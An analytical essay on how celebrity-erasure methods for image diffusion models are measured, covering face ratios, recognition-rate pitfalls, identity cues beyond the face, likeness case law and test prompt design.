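Lu and colleagues did not intend this. They wrote that an edited model's output should still look natural and should fall back on the broader category where one exists, which for a celebrity would be a person. Alongside their other results, they also plotted the proportion of pictures that contained a face. But H_c omits that proportion, so a table that ranks methods by H_c omits it too.

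### Two ways to lower the recognition rate

The face ratio is the share of generated pictures in which the detector finds a face. Suppose a model draws N pictures from the erased name, D of them contain a detected face, and GCD recognises the target in T of them. Since GCD can't recognise anyone without a face, all T pictures are among the D, and

T/N = (D/N) × (T/D)

recognition rate = face ratio × recognition rate among pictures with faces

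A developer can lower the product by changing whose face the model draws or by making it draw fewer faces. Here are two invented models with the same result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from Marchbank's name | 250 | 250 |
| Pictures with a detected face | 250 | 25 |
| Pictures recognised as Marchbank | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition rate, all pictures | 4% | 4% |
| Recognition rate, pictures with faces | 4% | 40% |

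Model A nearly always draws a stranger. Model B seldom draws a face, but when it does, the face is Marchbank's two times in five. If both models keep other celebrities equally well, they also have the same H_c. Yet a user who found a way to make Model B draw a face would be much more likely to get Marchbank's than a user of Model A.

Leaving out pictures without faces exposes the problem with Model B but creates another. Suppose a third model draws 249 empty gardens and one picture of Marchbank. Its recognition rate is 0.4% if every picture counts and 100% if only pictures with faces count. The 100% rate is based on a single picture, so it is almost no guide to what users will usually see.

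Counting a missing face as "not recognised" makes erasure look more successful, but it lowers the retention rate. Suppose an edit has damaged a model so badly that it draws a face in only half its pictures of other celebrities, though GCD identifies all the faces it does draw. The retention rate is 50% if every picture counts, but leaving out pictures without faces raises it to 100% and hides the damage. No single rule suits both measures, so papers would do better to give the face ratio alongside each rate.

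### Which rule do papers follow?

Farashah and colleagues state in the TEA paper that a picture with no detected face counts as not recognised, so their recognition rate is the product of the two factors above.

MACE's published figures suggest that its recognition rates leave out some pictures. Lu and colleagues generated 2,500 pictures of their 100 erased celebrities. If every picture counted, each rate would be a multiple of 0.04%, but many aren't. MACE's own 4.31% would mean 107.75 recognised pictures, and the 67.79% for a partial version of the method would mean 1,694.75. Dropping a few pictures could produce such rates. For example, 107 recognised pictures out of 2,483 is 4.31%.

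The obvious explanation is that the calculation left out pictures in which GCD found no face. Counting each face separately in pictures of several people could also produce such figures, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But if the calculation did leave out pictures without a detected face, missing faces could not directly have improved ESD's recognition rate in the MACE paper, whereas they do improve it in the TEA paper. The two papers use the same symbol, Acc_e, for different quantities.

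The unedited model's results also hint that the two papers may treat missing faces differently. The MACE paper reports a retention rate of 93.9% for Stable Diffusion v1.4, while Farashah and colleagues report 89.8% for the same model, celebrity list and prompts. Counting missing faces as failures would lower the second figure, but it would explain the whole gap only if about 4% of the unedited model's pictures lacked a detectable face. Different random seeds or image settings may be partly responsible.

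By contrast, no pictures seem to have been dropped from the count in the supplement to the GLoCE paper, *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025). The supplement reports the same kind of scores, labelled Acc_t, Acc_r and H_cc, for models with 50 erased celebrities. Allowing for rounding, all its recognition and retention rates are multiples of a sixth of a percentage point, as they would be with a fixed total of 600 pictures.

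Whether a test counts faceless pictures matters most when few pictures contain a face. If the person is recognized in 5% of all pictures, leaving out the faceless ones raises the rate to 5.1% when 98% of pictures contain a face, 7.6% when 66% do, and 50% when only 10% do. To compare methods across papers, readers need to know which rule each paper used, but the usual description, "top-1 accuracy", fits both.

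### How often do edited models leave out the face?

In 2024, Lu and colleagues noticed that ESD drew fewer faces than other methods. They called the results unpredictable and uncontrollable, and treated this more as a weakness of ESD than as a weakness of the recognition rate as a measure.

In 2026, Farashah and colleagues measured the effect across seven methods. They erased one person (Melania Trump), five people (including Adam Driver and Amy Adams) or ten, and generated 250 images from the erased names each time. The table gives the face ratios they report, including those for two methods not yet described. DES retrains the text encoder, and SAFREE leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the prompt's vectors and the partly generated image during generation. The last column is a calculation explained below.

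| Method | People erased | Face ratio | Recognition rate if only missing faces lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1, 5 and 10 | 66.0–73.6% | 64–71% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1 | 70.8% | 68% |
| AdvUnlearn | 5 | 82.8% | 80% |
| DES | 10 | 75.2% | 73% |
| SAFREE | 1, 5 and 10 | 90.0–94.0% | 87–91% |
| TEA | 1, 5 and 10 | at least 96.8% | at least 93% |
| UCE and GLoCE | 1, 5 and 10 | above 98% | above 94% |

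ESD's lowest count of pictures in which GCD found no face was 85 out of 250. For UCE and GLoCE, the count was below five.

Two of the five prompts ask for a sketch or an oil painting, and MTCNN may struggle to detect drawn faces. But every method was tested on the same prompts, and MTCNN found faces in nearly all the pictures from UCE and GLoCE, so a general difficulty with artwork can't explain why ESD's figure is 25 to 30 points lower. ESD may still distort some sketched faces just enough that the detector misses them but a human would still see a face.

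The ratio can also err in the other direction. GCD looks for every face in a picture, and one of the prompts places the celebrity at a public event. A picture of Marchbank with her back to the camera could still count as containing a face if the detector found someone in the crowd behind her.

The samples are also fairly small. With 250 pictures, the 66% figure has a sampling error of about six points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pictures come from at most ten people. The difference between AdvUnlearn's 70.8% and 82.8% may be due more to Melania Trump's pictures than to the number of people erased. The gap between ESD and UCE is much too large to be explained by sampling error, though it could be smaller or larger for other celebrities.

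The face ratio can also help developers choose between designs by showing why a score improved. When Lee and colleagues tried different anchors for GLoCE, the recognition rate was 9.7% with "a person" and 1.2% with concepts chosen to be unlike the target, while the retention rate fell only from 96.5% to 95.2%. Readers can't tell from these rates whether the better anchors produced more convincing strangers or fewer people. Lee and colleagues report that anchors such as "an object" or an empty prompt often spoiled the part of the picture where the celebrity would have been. Farashah and colleagues later measured a face ratio above 98% for GLoCE, which suggests that it gets its low recognition rate mostly by changing faces.

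### How much of the score can missing faces explain?

Suppose an edit made the model draw fewer faces but left the remaining ones exactly as they were. GCD would then recognise the same share of faces as before, about 96.5%, and the overall recognition rate would be

0.66 × 96.5% ≈ 64%

at ESD's lowest face ratio. The last column of the table applies this calculation to every method. Even in the least favourable case, where all the lost faces were ones that GCD would have recognised, the rate would fall only by the 34 points of missing faces, to 62.5%. The 96.5% comes from the MACE paper's 100 celebrities, who include everyone in the TEA experiment, so it may be slightly off for the smaller groups.

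A recognition rate well below 62% therefore means that many of the remaining faces have changed. Farashah and colleagues plot ESD's recognition rate in a chart without printing the number, and describe it only as low. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure, as these possibilities show:

| Assumed recognition rate for ESD | Total fall from 96.5% | Least that changed faces must explain | Recognition among pictures with faces |
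|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5 points | 61.5 points | 1.5% |
| 5% | 91.5 points | 57.5 points | 7.6% |
| 10% | 86.5 points | 52.5 points | 15.2% |

In each case, changed faces must account for more than 60% of the fall, and missing faces for at most 34 points. Missing faces therefore explain only part of ESD's success on this test. When ESD does draw a person, that person is usually no longer recognisable as the target.

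The missing faces account for at most 34 points of the score, and may account for far fewer. In the middle row, GCD recognises the target in 7.6% of the pictures with faces. If ESD had drawn a face in every picture, and GCD had recognised the target in the extra faces at the same rate, the overall recognition rate would have been 7.6% instead of 5%, so the missing faces would account for only 2.6 points.

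The two answers differ because they depend on different assumptions about what the pictures without faces would otherwise have shown. If they would have shown Marchbank, each empty garden hides a failure, and the large figure is right. If they would have shown strangers, the edit had already succeeded, and the empty gardens add hardly anything. Neither the recognition rate nor the face ratio can show which assumption is right, because both measure only the pictures the model made.

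Missing faces therefore distort ESD's score less than Model B's. They lowered Model B's recognition rate from 40% to 4%, which would mislead a reader about the model, while the plausible correction for ESD is a few percentage points. That could still change the order of methods with close scores. GLoCE, for example, had a recognition rate of 5.2% after five or ten erasures, or 13 pictures out of 250. If GCD had also recognised the target in 13 of 250 ESD pictures at ESD's lowest face ratio, the scores would tie, but the rate among pictures with faces would be 7.9% for ESD and at most 5.3% for GLoCE.

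Missing faces are a much smaller concern for TEA's score. Its recognition rate was below 1%, and at least 96.8% of its pictures contained faces, so GCD recognised the target in at most about 1% of the faces. This shows only that the ordinary prompts produce other people, because TEA doesn't change the image network or whatever it learned about the target.

### When an edit damages everyone

A model can also reach a low recognition rate by drawing people badly in general. For example, the version of MACE that merged its adapters by weighted average had a recognition rate of 0.08%, or about 2 pictures in 2,500, but a retention rate of only 32.16%.

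A rough calculation separates the general damage from the intended erasure. The edit cut recognition of the other celebrities from 93.9% to 32.2%. The same proportional damage would have cut recognition of the erased celebrities from 96.5% to about 33%, which is roughly two thirds of the method's apparent success. The rest of the fall, from 33% to almost nothing, was specific to the erased celebrities.

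Lu and colleagues also varied how long they trained a version of MACE that adjusts only the value matrices, which determine the information each word adds to the picture:

| Training steps | Recognition rate | Retention rate | H_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 82.4% | 83.5 |
| 10 | 10.5% | 77.8% | 83.3 |
| 25 | 3.3% | 62.7% | 76.1 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 38.7% | 55.6 |

More training steadily improved the recognition rate and degraded the model's images of everyone else. The 50-step model has the best recognition rate of the four but the worst H_c, so reporting only the recognition rate would make it look like the best model.

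H_c reflects this kind of damage because its formula includes retention, but models that fail in opposite ways can get similar scores. The weighted-average version scored 48.7. A version that edited only the words around the name scored 46.7 with the opposite fault. It kept 85% of the other celebrities recognisable, but it also left two thirds of the pictures of erased celebrities recognisable.

General damage can make a model seem to forget people nobody asked it to forget. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, compared methods for erasing nudity and used GCD to check whether the edited models could still draw celebrities. They generated 2,750 pictures of 110 people from the MACE list. Their own method kept 90.7% recognisable, but models edited with MACE and with another method, Co-Erasing, failed to reproduce the celebrities' appearance. Han and Li argue that strong removal of nudity tends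 to harm pictures of people more broadly, because nudity is so closely tied to human bodies. If a researcher had presented one of those 110 people as the target of erasure, the damaged models' low recognition rate would have looked like successful forgetting.

The retention rate guards against this only if the people in the retained group resemble the target in the relevant ways. Suppose an edit damages every red-haired actress and nobody else. A test that keeps a hundred celebrities, three of them red-haired actresses, would lose at most three points of retention. Marchbank's recognition rate would look like precise erasure, even though the edit had damaged a whole type of face.

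### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far have assumed that GCD correctly identifies the faces it detects. Faces from an edited model are harder to recognise than those from an ordinary one, because they are often only partly altered. They may combine Marchbank's jaw with somebody else's eyes, or have partly smeared features. GIPHY's accuracy tests included no such faces.

Wei and colleagues examined a similar difficulty with objects while building their EMMA benchmark. They used MACE, UCE and ESD to erase bicycles, backpacks, cats and fire hydrants, took 50 pictures for each combination of object and method, and listed by hand what each picture contained. They compared their lists with the labels from three automatic classifiers. The score was the number of labels in both lists divided by the number in either. If a picture shows a person, a handbag and a backpack, and a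 classifier lists those three plus a suitcase, the score is 3/4.

| Classifier | Unedited model | Average of the three edited models |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, which labels several objects at once | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes a caption | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| CLIP, which matches pictures with words | 0.97 | 0.51 |

All three classifiers were nearly perfect on the unedited model's pictures and much worse on those from edited models. Scores also depended more on the classifier than on the erasure method. ML-Decoder's scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.70 across the three methods, while the three classifiers' averages ranged from 0.37 to 0.68.

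Part of the drop may come from a difference in prompts. The unedited model received only prompts that named the object, while the edited models also received prompts that described it indirectly, which may have produced busier scenes. The score also penalises every wrong label, including a missed handbag unrelated to the erased object, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier misses the target, let alone GCD's error rate on faces. It does show that high accuracy on an unedited model doesn't reliably predict accuracy after an edit.

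For celebrities, the error could be in either direction. If GCD fails to recognise a slightly distorted Marchbank that her fans would recognise at once, the recognition rate makes the erasure look better than it is. This error seems more likely, because GCD covers more than 2,300 names and a small shift in the embedding may give another name the highest score. But if an edit redirects Marchbank to a very similar actress, GCD could also label the face as Marchbank when a person would see somebody else.

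A nudity detector understated the success of one edit. When Farashah and colleagues transferred TEA's edited text encoders to FLUX, the usual detector flagged nudity in 48.1% of the images from one set of attack prompts. They looked at flagged images and found clothed people whose bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests had triggered the detector. A second model, which rates the image as a whole, flagged only 16.5% of the same images.

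## Is a picture without the face still a picture of the person?

Suppose a model edited to erase Odile Marchbank is prompted twice with her name. It draws an empty garden the first time, and the second time a woman with Marchbank's hair, coat and stance, facing away from the camera. A face recogniser finds no face in either picture, so neither counts against the edit. Few people would call the garden a picture of Marchbank. The second picture is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how well people and machines can recognise someone without seeing her face, and on what the erasure was for.

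### Why a missing face might be good enough

Much of the harm of a deepfake depends on the face. In a fake sexual image, the model invents the body, and the face usually connects it to a real woman. If nobody can tell who the picture shows, it can't deceive anyone about her, and it makes little difference to her whether the model drew a stranger or no person at all.

Researchers in a neighbouring field already count missing faces as success. Someone who wants fake pictures of a colleague can customise an existing image model by training it a little further on a few of her photographs. In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) add faint noise to photographs beforehand so that a model customised on them produces ruined pictures. When they customised Stable Diffusion on unprotected photographs and asked for a photo of the person, every picture contained a detectable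 face, compared with 28% when the photographs were protected.

This is a sensible goal for them, because the only user they inconvenience is the one making the fakes. But their figures also show a weakness in relying on missing faces. The average similarity between the generated faces and the real person fell from 0.498 to 0.117, and this average counts a picture without a face as 0. Dividing by the share of pictures with a face gives the similarity of the faces that did appear:

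0.117 / 0.281 ≈ 0.42

Those faces resembled the person almost as much as before. On a second set of photographs, the result of the same calculation fell from 0.48 to 0.25, so the faces themselves had also changed. A deepfake maker needs only one usable picture, and in the first case a hundred generated pictures would still include about 28 with a face, many of them probably a fair likeness.

The requirements that Lu and colleagues set for MACE also seem to allow faceless pictures. They accept replacing a concept with either its broader category, such as a person in place of a celebrity, or something generic, such as "sky". The generic option does not seem limited to concepts that lack a broader category, because their own illustration redirects "airplane" to "sky" although "vehicle" was available. A thoroughly different scene, such as a garden, could therefore presumably replace an actress.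 A smeared face would still fail, because the output also has to look natural.

### What a model loses when it stops drawing people

Yet Lu and colleagues object when ESD does something similar. They describe its low share of pictures with faces as "limited conceptual integrity", meaning that the output is no longer the kind of thing the user asked for. Their written requirements don't clearly support this objection, but there is a good practical reason for it.

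Suppose a dentist who is also called Odile Marchbank wants a poster of herself at work, or a novelist wants a picture of a character with that name. If the edit redirects the name to "a person", both get a picture of some woman. If it pushes the model away from people, they may get an empty dental surgery or a figure with a distorted head. The actress asked the developer to stop the model from drawing her, not everyone who shares her name.

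The loss is small if the developer erases one unusual name and the edit affects nothing else. It grows with the number of names, since many ordinary people will share a name with someone on a list of a thousand celebrities. But this objection is about the model's usefulness, and someone who cares only about protecting the actress could accept the loss. To persuade that person, one would have to show that a picture without her face can still harm her.

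### Recognising someone whose face is hidden

A face recogniser does not use most of the picture. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) examines what else can identify someone in an ordinary snapshot: the shape and appearance of the body, attributes such as age and gender, and the scene. None of these always works. In one example, a system that relies on the head and body fails to identify a surfer because the pose is unusual.

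*Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) measured how much these cues reveal. It used a research collection of Flickr photographs labelled with the identities of the people in them. For each person, a recogniser learned from about ten labelled pictures and then had to name the same person in new ones, choosing among hundreds of people. The researchers left the heads visible, blurred them or covered them with a black box, and retrained the recogniser for each kind of covering. The new pictures came either from the same event as the labelled ones or from a different day. The table gives the share of people the recogniser named correctly.

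| Head in the picture | Same event | Different day |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% |
| Black box | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Hiding the head hardly protected anyone in pictures from the same event, presumably because people were still wearing the same clothes. In pictures from a different day, a black box over the head removed more than two thirds of the correct answers, but the recogniser was still right about three times as often as guessing would be. Oh and colleagues then built a stronger system that also compared unlabelled pictures from the same album. In a separate test with every head blacked out, it named 71.3% of people at the same event and 23.9% on a different day.

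These results can support either answer. The black box covered the hair as well as the face, so a picture that hides only the face may reveal more. But the recogniser chose from a limited list, which is much easier than identifying a stranger from the whole population. The best results also depended on clothes, which people change from day to day.

For a celebrity, the same-event column may be the more relevant one, because a famous costume can identify an actress for years, far longer than a jumper identifies an ordinary person. Fans have seen Marchbank in her detective's coat in every episode of *Harbour Nine*, and a model trained on thousands of stills may have learned to generate her in it.

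Blurring left about twice as many people recognisable on a different day as the black box did, so a smeared face may also leave a person recognisable. The comparison is imperfect because a blurred photograph is computed from the real face and keeps some of its information, while an edited model may produce a smear that never contained Marchbank's features.

Later work on other kinds of pictures also finds that the body helps identify a person. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) notes that systems for tracking people between cameras use clothing, gait and the things people carry, and that methods based on pose work even after a change of clothes. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) reports that a full-body recogniser beat a face recogniser on images of people in modest dress, and that combining the two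 slightly lowered accuracy. Many of those faces were partly covered, so the result is weak evidence about studio portraits, where the face is large and sharp.

Even replacing the body may not be enough. In *My Body My Choice*, Çiftçi, Tanrıverdi and Demir (2024) replaced people in surveillance pictures with very different-looking bodies in the same pose. The share of pictures for which a recogniser's first match was the right person fell from 61.3% to 25.8%. All the match rates reported for this test are multiples of 1/31, so it probably used only 31 pictures. The number of correct matches would then have fallen from 19 to 8. With so few pictures, it is hard to tell whether the pose and background identified people or some of the matches were luck.

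These findings complicate the argument against faceless pictures, because the same cues can survive in a picture with a stranger's face, especially if the edit changes little else. Such a picture could retain more of Marchbank than an empty garden does, although the recogniser scores both as successes. Viewers can at least see from the stranger's face that they are looking at somebody else. When the face is hidden, they see the coat and the hair but nothing to show that the person isn't Marchbank.

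### Measuring what remains after masking the face

Wang and colleagues tried to measure identity outside the face directly. Their protective noise has two parts. One makes the customised model's pictures unattractive as a whole, as judged by a program trained on human preferences, and the other does the same for the detected face. To test whether the whole-picture part was necessary, they masked every detected face in the generated pictures. They then compared the masked pictures with clean photographs of the person using CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content.

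| Protection | Similarity after masking faces |
|---|---|
| Aimed at the face only | 0.430 |
| Aimed at the whole picture only | 0.403 |
| Both | 0.381 |

A lower figure means less resemblance. Protection aimed only at the face left the most similarity elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues conclude that information outside the face also supports identity. They mention hair, the outline of the head, pose, clothing, lighting and the scene.

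The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. CLIP similarity reflects a picture's general content, so two portraits of different women against a grey wall may score as similar. Without knowing the similarity between photographs of different people, a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.38 means that a good deal of the person remains or that nothing does. The noise also ruins whole pictures, which lowers their similarity to a clean photograph whoever is in them.

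The mask may also have missed some faces, because it covered only those the detector found. In the main tests, the detector found a face in 56% of pictures made with whole-picture protection, 41% with face protection and 28% with both. If detection rates were similar for the pictures in the masked comparison, most pictures made with both protections had no mask, and any distorted faces in them stayed in the comparison.

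Wang and colleagues did not study erased models either. A model customised on a handful of photographs can easily learn the jumper and kitchen in them as well as the face. Stable Diffusion learned a celebrity from hundreds or thousands of pictures with different clothes and backgrounds, so it should associate the person less strongly with any one of them, except where a costume or setting keeps recurring. Erasure may also remove more than the face. MACE, for example, weakens the name's influence over everything within the person's outline, including the clothes.

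A better test for erased models would mask the whole head in every picture, whether or not a detector found a face. People who know Marchbank's work, or a full-body recogniser, would then try to pick her out from other red-haired actresses. The same test on the unedited model would show how recognisable she was before the erasure, and pictures of a fictional red-haired woman would show how often people choose Marchbank by chance.

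### What courts count as a likeness

Lu and colleagues present MACE partly as a way to protect celebrities' rights in their portraits. Long before image models existed, judges decided what such rights cover by asking whether people could tell who was in a picture.

The closest case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc.* (1984). A company advertised a cellulite product with a photograph of a woman and her four-year-old daughter bathing naked in a stream, seen from behind with neither face visible. The woman's husband saw the advertisement in a magazine and said he had recognised them immediately.

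State law prohibited advertisers from using a person's "name, portrait or picture" without written consent. The court reasoned that "portrait" presumably meant an image with a face, so "picture" had to cover some images without one. It held that a jury could find the pair identifiable from their hair, bone structure, body contours, stature and posture. It said a photograph of a hand or foot with no identifying features would not be enough. It also said the case differed from an earlier one about a picture of one of a boy's ears and part of the back of his head.

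An opinion from the lower court in *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc* disagreed, finding nothing in the photograph to distinguish the two from "millions of other people". The husband was also unusually well placed to recognise them, because he knew both intimately and had been at the stream, where he chased the photographer away. His evidence shows that a close relative can recognise a body from behind, but not how many other readers could have done so.

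A person's surroundings can also identify him. *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court that covers California, concerned a cigarette commercial that used a photograph of a racing car with its driver inside. The driver's features were not visible, and the advertiser had changed the car's number from 11 to 71, but the car was still red, with a narrow white pinstripe and an oval background for the number that no other driver used. Several viewers recognised it as Lothar Motschenbacher's car and assumed that the cigarette company sponsored him.

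The trial judge had ruled that the driver was anonymous. The Ninth Circuit agreed that his "likeness" was unrecognisable, but held that the judge had ignored the car's markings, which might still identify him. It sent the case back without deciding whether they did.

The Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992) went further, because the picture contained no human being. A Samsung advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery, turning letters on the set of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. The court decided that the robot was not her "likeness" under a California statute, but that a jury could still consider her separate claim that Samsung had used her identity. One judge dissented on that claim because he found no California decision that allowed it without a name or likeness, and he didn't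 think the robot amounted to her identity.

The majority's reasoning applies well to image models. Many women wear blond wigs and long gowns, and a few may turn letters on a board, but only White did all this on that set. Cues that mean little separately can identify someone together. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one generated woman in 20 has long red hair, one in 100 wears a long green coat and one in 50 stands on a quay at night. If these details were independent, all three would appear in one picture in 100,000. Coats and quays probably appear together more often than independence would imply, but a fan of *Harbour Nine* who saw all three details would still think of Marchbank.

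American courts developed this broad idea of identity for advertising, where a company profits from somebody's fame. The AI Downside's *If AI Clones Your Face or Voice, What Can You Actually Do?* (2026) points out that the right of publicity, which White relied on, is much less useful against fakes made to humiliate or defraud. It also describes a Danish proposal to give everyone a right over their own face, body and voice.

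European data-protection law is already broader. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if others can identify her directly or indirectly, for instance from her name, her location, or factors specific to her physical, physiological, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. The definition doesn't mention the face. Recital 26, which explains how to apply it, says to consider all the means anybody is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including singling a person out.

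Under this definition, a back view of Marchbank in her famous coat could well be personal data. A picture of the empty garden would not identify her on its own, but even that might be personal data if a company stores it with the prompt "Odile Marchbank in a garden", because the record then contains her name.

### When removing the face is enough

Face removal works best against sexual deepfakes and other fakes that need a convincing portrait. An empty garden is useless for that purpose, and a faceless body usually is too. The Cohen case shows that there are exceptions, but the photograph there showed the woman's actual body. A model usually generates a made-up body, unless it has learned something distinctive such as a tattoo. The larger risk is that the model will still sometimes produce the face.

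A caption can make almost any faceless picture deceptive. Somebody could post a picture of a red-haired woman from behind, captioned "Odile Marchbank leaving a clinic", and many people would believe it. But a model that had never seen Marchbank could draw that picture from a description, so no form of erasure would prevent it. To judge an erasure fairly, we should compare the edited model with one that never saw her. By that standard, the erasure has failed only if her name still makes the model draw her coat, build or setting when the user hasn't asked for them.

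Face removal is much less reliable against fake endorsements. Motschenbacher and White both complained about advertisements that did not show their faces, and a picture of Marchbank's coat on the *Harbour Nine* quay could sell raincoats in the same way. The face test gives an empty garden and a faceless detective the same score, even though only the detective might still suggest an endorsement.

Removing the face does least for someone who objects to a company's use of her photographs. She may want the model to keep nothing it learned from them, and she can't tell from a picture with no face whether it has kept anything.

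## Do the test prompts give the identity a chance to appear?

A low recognition rate is evidence of forgetting only if the original model shows the person when given the same prompt. Suppose a researcher enters "Odile Marchbank from behind" into an edited model two hundred times, and the face recogniser identifies her in 0% of the pictures. The unedited model would probably have scored 0% as well, because a face recogniser can't identify the back of a head.

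Checking this means dividing the edited model's recognition rate, which is the share of its pictures in which the recogniser identifies the target, by the unedited model's rate. The result is the fraction of the original rate that remains after the edit. A rate of 3% after the edit is an excellent result if the original rate was 90%, because only one thirtieth of it remains. If the original rate was 4%, three quarters of it remains, and the edit did very little.

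### Portraits

Most celebrity tests ask for a plain portrait, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. The unedited model does well on these prompts because researchers choose celebrities it can draw. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, for example, takes its 50 targets from MACE's list of easily recognised celebrities. It generates 25 pictures of each person, using five prompt templates with five random seeds each.

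It also uses a negative prompt, a list of things for the model to avoid, which includes "bad anatomy", "blurry" and "cropped". This makes a clear, fully framed face more likely, which helps when testing for identity. But it could also hide an edit's tendency to produce distorted or headless people, which users would see if they didn't add a negative prompt.

Portrait prompts don't test whether a user can get an image of Marchbank by asking for her on a motorbike, writing the prompt in Spanish, naming one of her roles or putting her beside a co-star. Lu and colleagues checked the MACE list only on portraits, so each of these kinds of prompt needs its own baseline.

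### Other scenes and other languages

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counted how many prompts earlier papers used per concept. The ESD and UCE papers used one, and the MACE paper used five. The new benchmark, HUB, uses 10,000 for its main test. A language model listed features that could vary in a picture of each celebrity, such as clothing, actions and surroundings, then wrote prompts combining up to three of them. One prompt describes Ariana Grande leaning against a sports car.

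They erased ten celebrities, each from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5, and used GCD to check whether the generated faces were still recognizable. They also translated 1,000 of each celebrity's prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The table gives average recognition rates for the unedited model and four of the seven methods they tested.

| Model | English prompts | Translated prompts |
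|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.8% | 68.6% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Ablating Concepts | 2.2% | 12.8% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The unedited model's 62.8% is well below its usual rate for portraits, presumably because some scenes leave the face small or turned away. It is still high enough to make the test informative. MACE and UCE did stop these names from producing a recognisable face in a wide range of scenes. ESD was the weakest of the seven on the English prompts, where 13.5% of recognisable pictures remained.

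Translating the prompts made little difference except for Ablating Concepts, which trains the model to respond to the name as it responds to an anchor. Two people account for most of the increase in recognition. Taylor Swift's recognition rate was 2.1% in English and between 42% and 49% in the other five languages, while Tom Cruise's was 0.5% in English and between 33% and 44% elsewhere. Their names are the same in all six languages, so the rest of the prompt must have caused the increase. Both erasures would have looked nearly complete in an English-only test.

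HUB separately tests whether the picture still contains the other things the prompt mentioned. A language model writes a question about each one, and a model that can read images answers it. The questions leave out the celebrity, so a picture of the sports car with nobody beside it can pass. Like the recognition rate, this test can't distinguish a picture of a stranger from a picture with no person in it.

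### Descriptions without a name

A description that identifies Marchbank without naming her should be a harder test of forgetting, provided the original model can draw her from it. Wei and colleagues included such descriptions in EMMA. They randomly picked 300 people from GCD's list, discarded those whom Stable Diffusion couldn't draw reliably, and selected 50, aiming for a balance of gender and ethnicity. They tested five erasure methods, making 30 pictures from each prompt.

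Some prompts contained the name, as in "a photo of Taylor Swift". Others joined it to another word, as in "confidentTaylorSwift". For the rest, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT write five short descriptions of each person and expand them into longer ones. They asked it to use "distinctive traits, career highlights, or cultural impact" and leave out the name.

EMMA reports the share of pictures in which GCD does not recognise the target. The table converts this into recognition rates. Forget-Me-Not, which reduces the model's attention to the name, has its own baseline because Wei and colleagues applied it to a different version of Stable Diffusion.

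| Model | Name | Fused name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 89.7% | 75.3% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Ablating Concepts | 29.0% | 32.7% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| ESD | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| MACE | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| UCE | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Unedited v2.1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 78.0% | 49.9% | 14.3% | 13.9% |

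On EMMA's scale, unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 is scored as having erased the celebrity in 96.0% of pictures made from short descriptions and 92.5% of those made from long ones. UCE's score of 99.7% on short descriptions is only 3.7 points better than no edit at all. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the original model's failure gives high scores "by default".

Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match descriptions of ten of the celebrities with names, choosing from five each time, and 93% of their answers were right. This shows only that people can identify a celebrity from a description when the right name is among the options. An image model has to turn a description into a particular face, and it learned faces from captions, which probably name a celebrity far more often than they recount her career.

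Dividing MACE's rate by the unedited model's may not show how much of the identity survives, because MACE's rate is between 2% and 3% for every kind of prompt and may largely reflect mistaken matches. If a description mentions red hair, for example, the model may draw a red-haired stranger, whom GCD has to match to a name. On short descriptions, MACE's rate is about half the unedited model's. If the matches were correct, this would mean that half the recognisable pictures survived, a serious leak compared with only 3% for names. A better test would keep only the descriptions from which the unedited model usually draws the right person. There may be a few, since ten descriptions out of 250 that always worked would be enough to produce the unedited model's 4% rate.

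The fused names are more useful, because the unedited model still draws the right person three times in four. They also show why an edited model's recognition rate should be compared with the unedited model's. For Ablating Concepts, the recognition rate rises only slightly between plain and fused names, from 29.0% to 32.7%. But the unedited model's rate is lower for fused names, so the edited model's rate rises from 32% to 43% of the unedited model's.

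Two of the edited models seem to draw people from descriptions better than the unedited ones do. With Ablating Concepts, for instance, the rate on short descriptions is more than twice the baseline. Erasing a celebrity is very unlikely to have improved the model's ability to draw her from a description of her career. In EMMA's retention tests, GCD similarly recognised 89.9% of randomly chosen other celebrities after editing with MACE, but only 78.7% before. The methods use different code to generate pictures, and Ablating Concepts also runs more denoising steps, which may explain some of this. A baseline is fair only if the unedited model runs with the same settings as the edited one.

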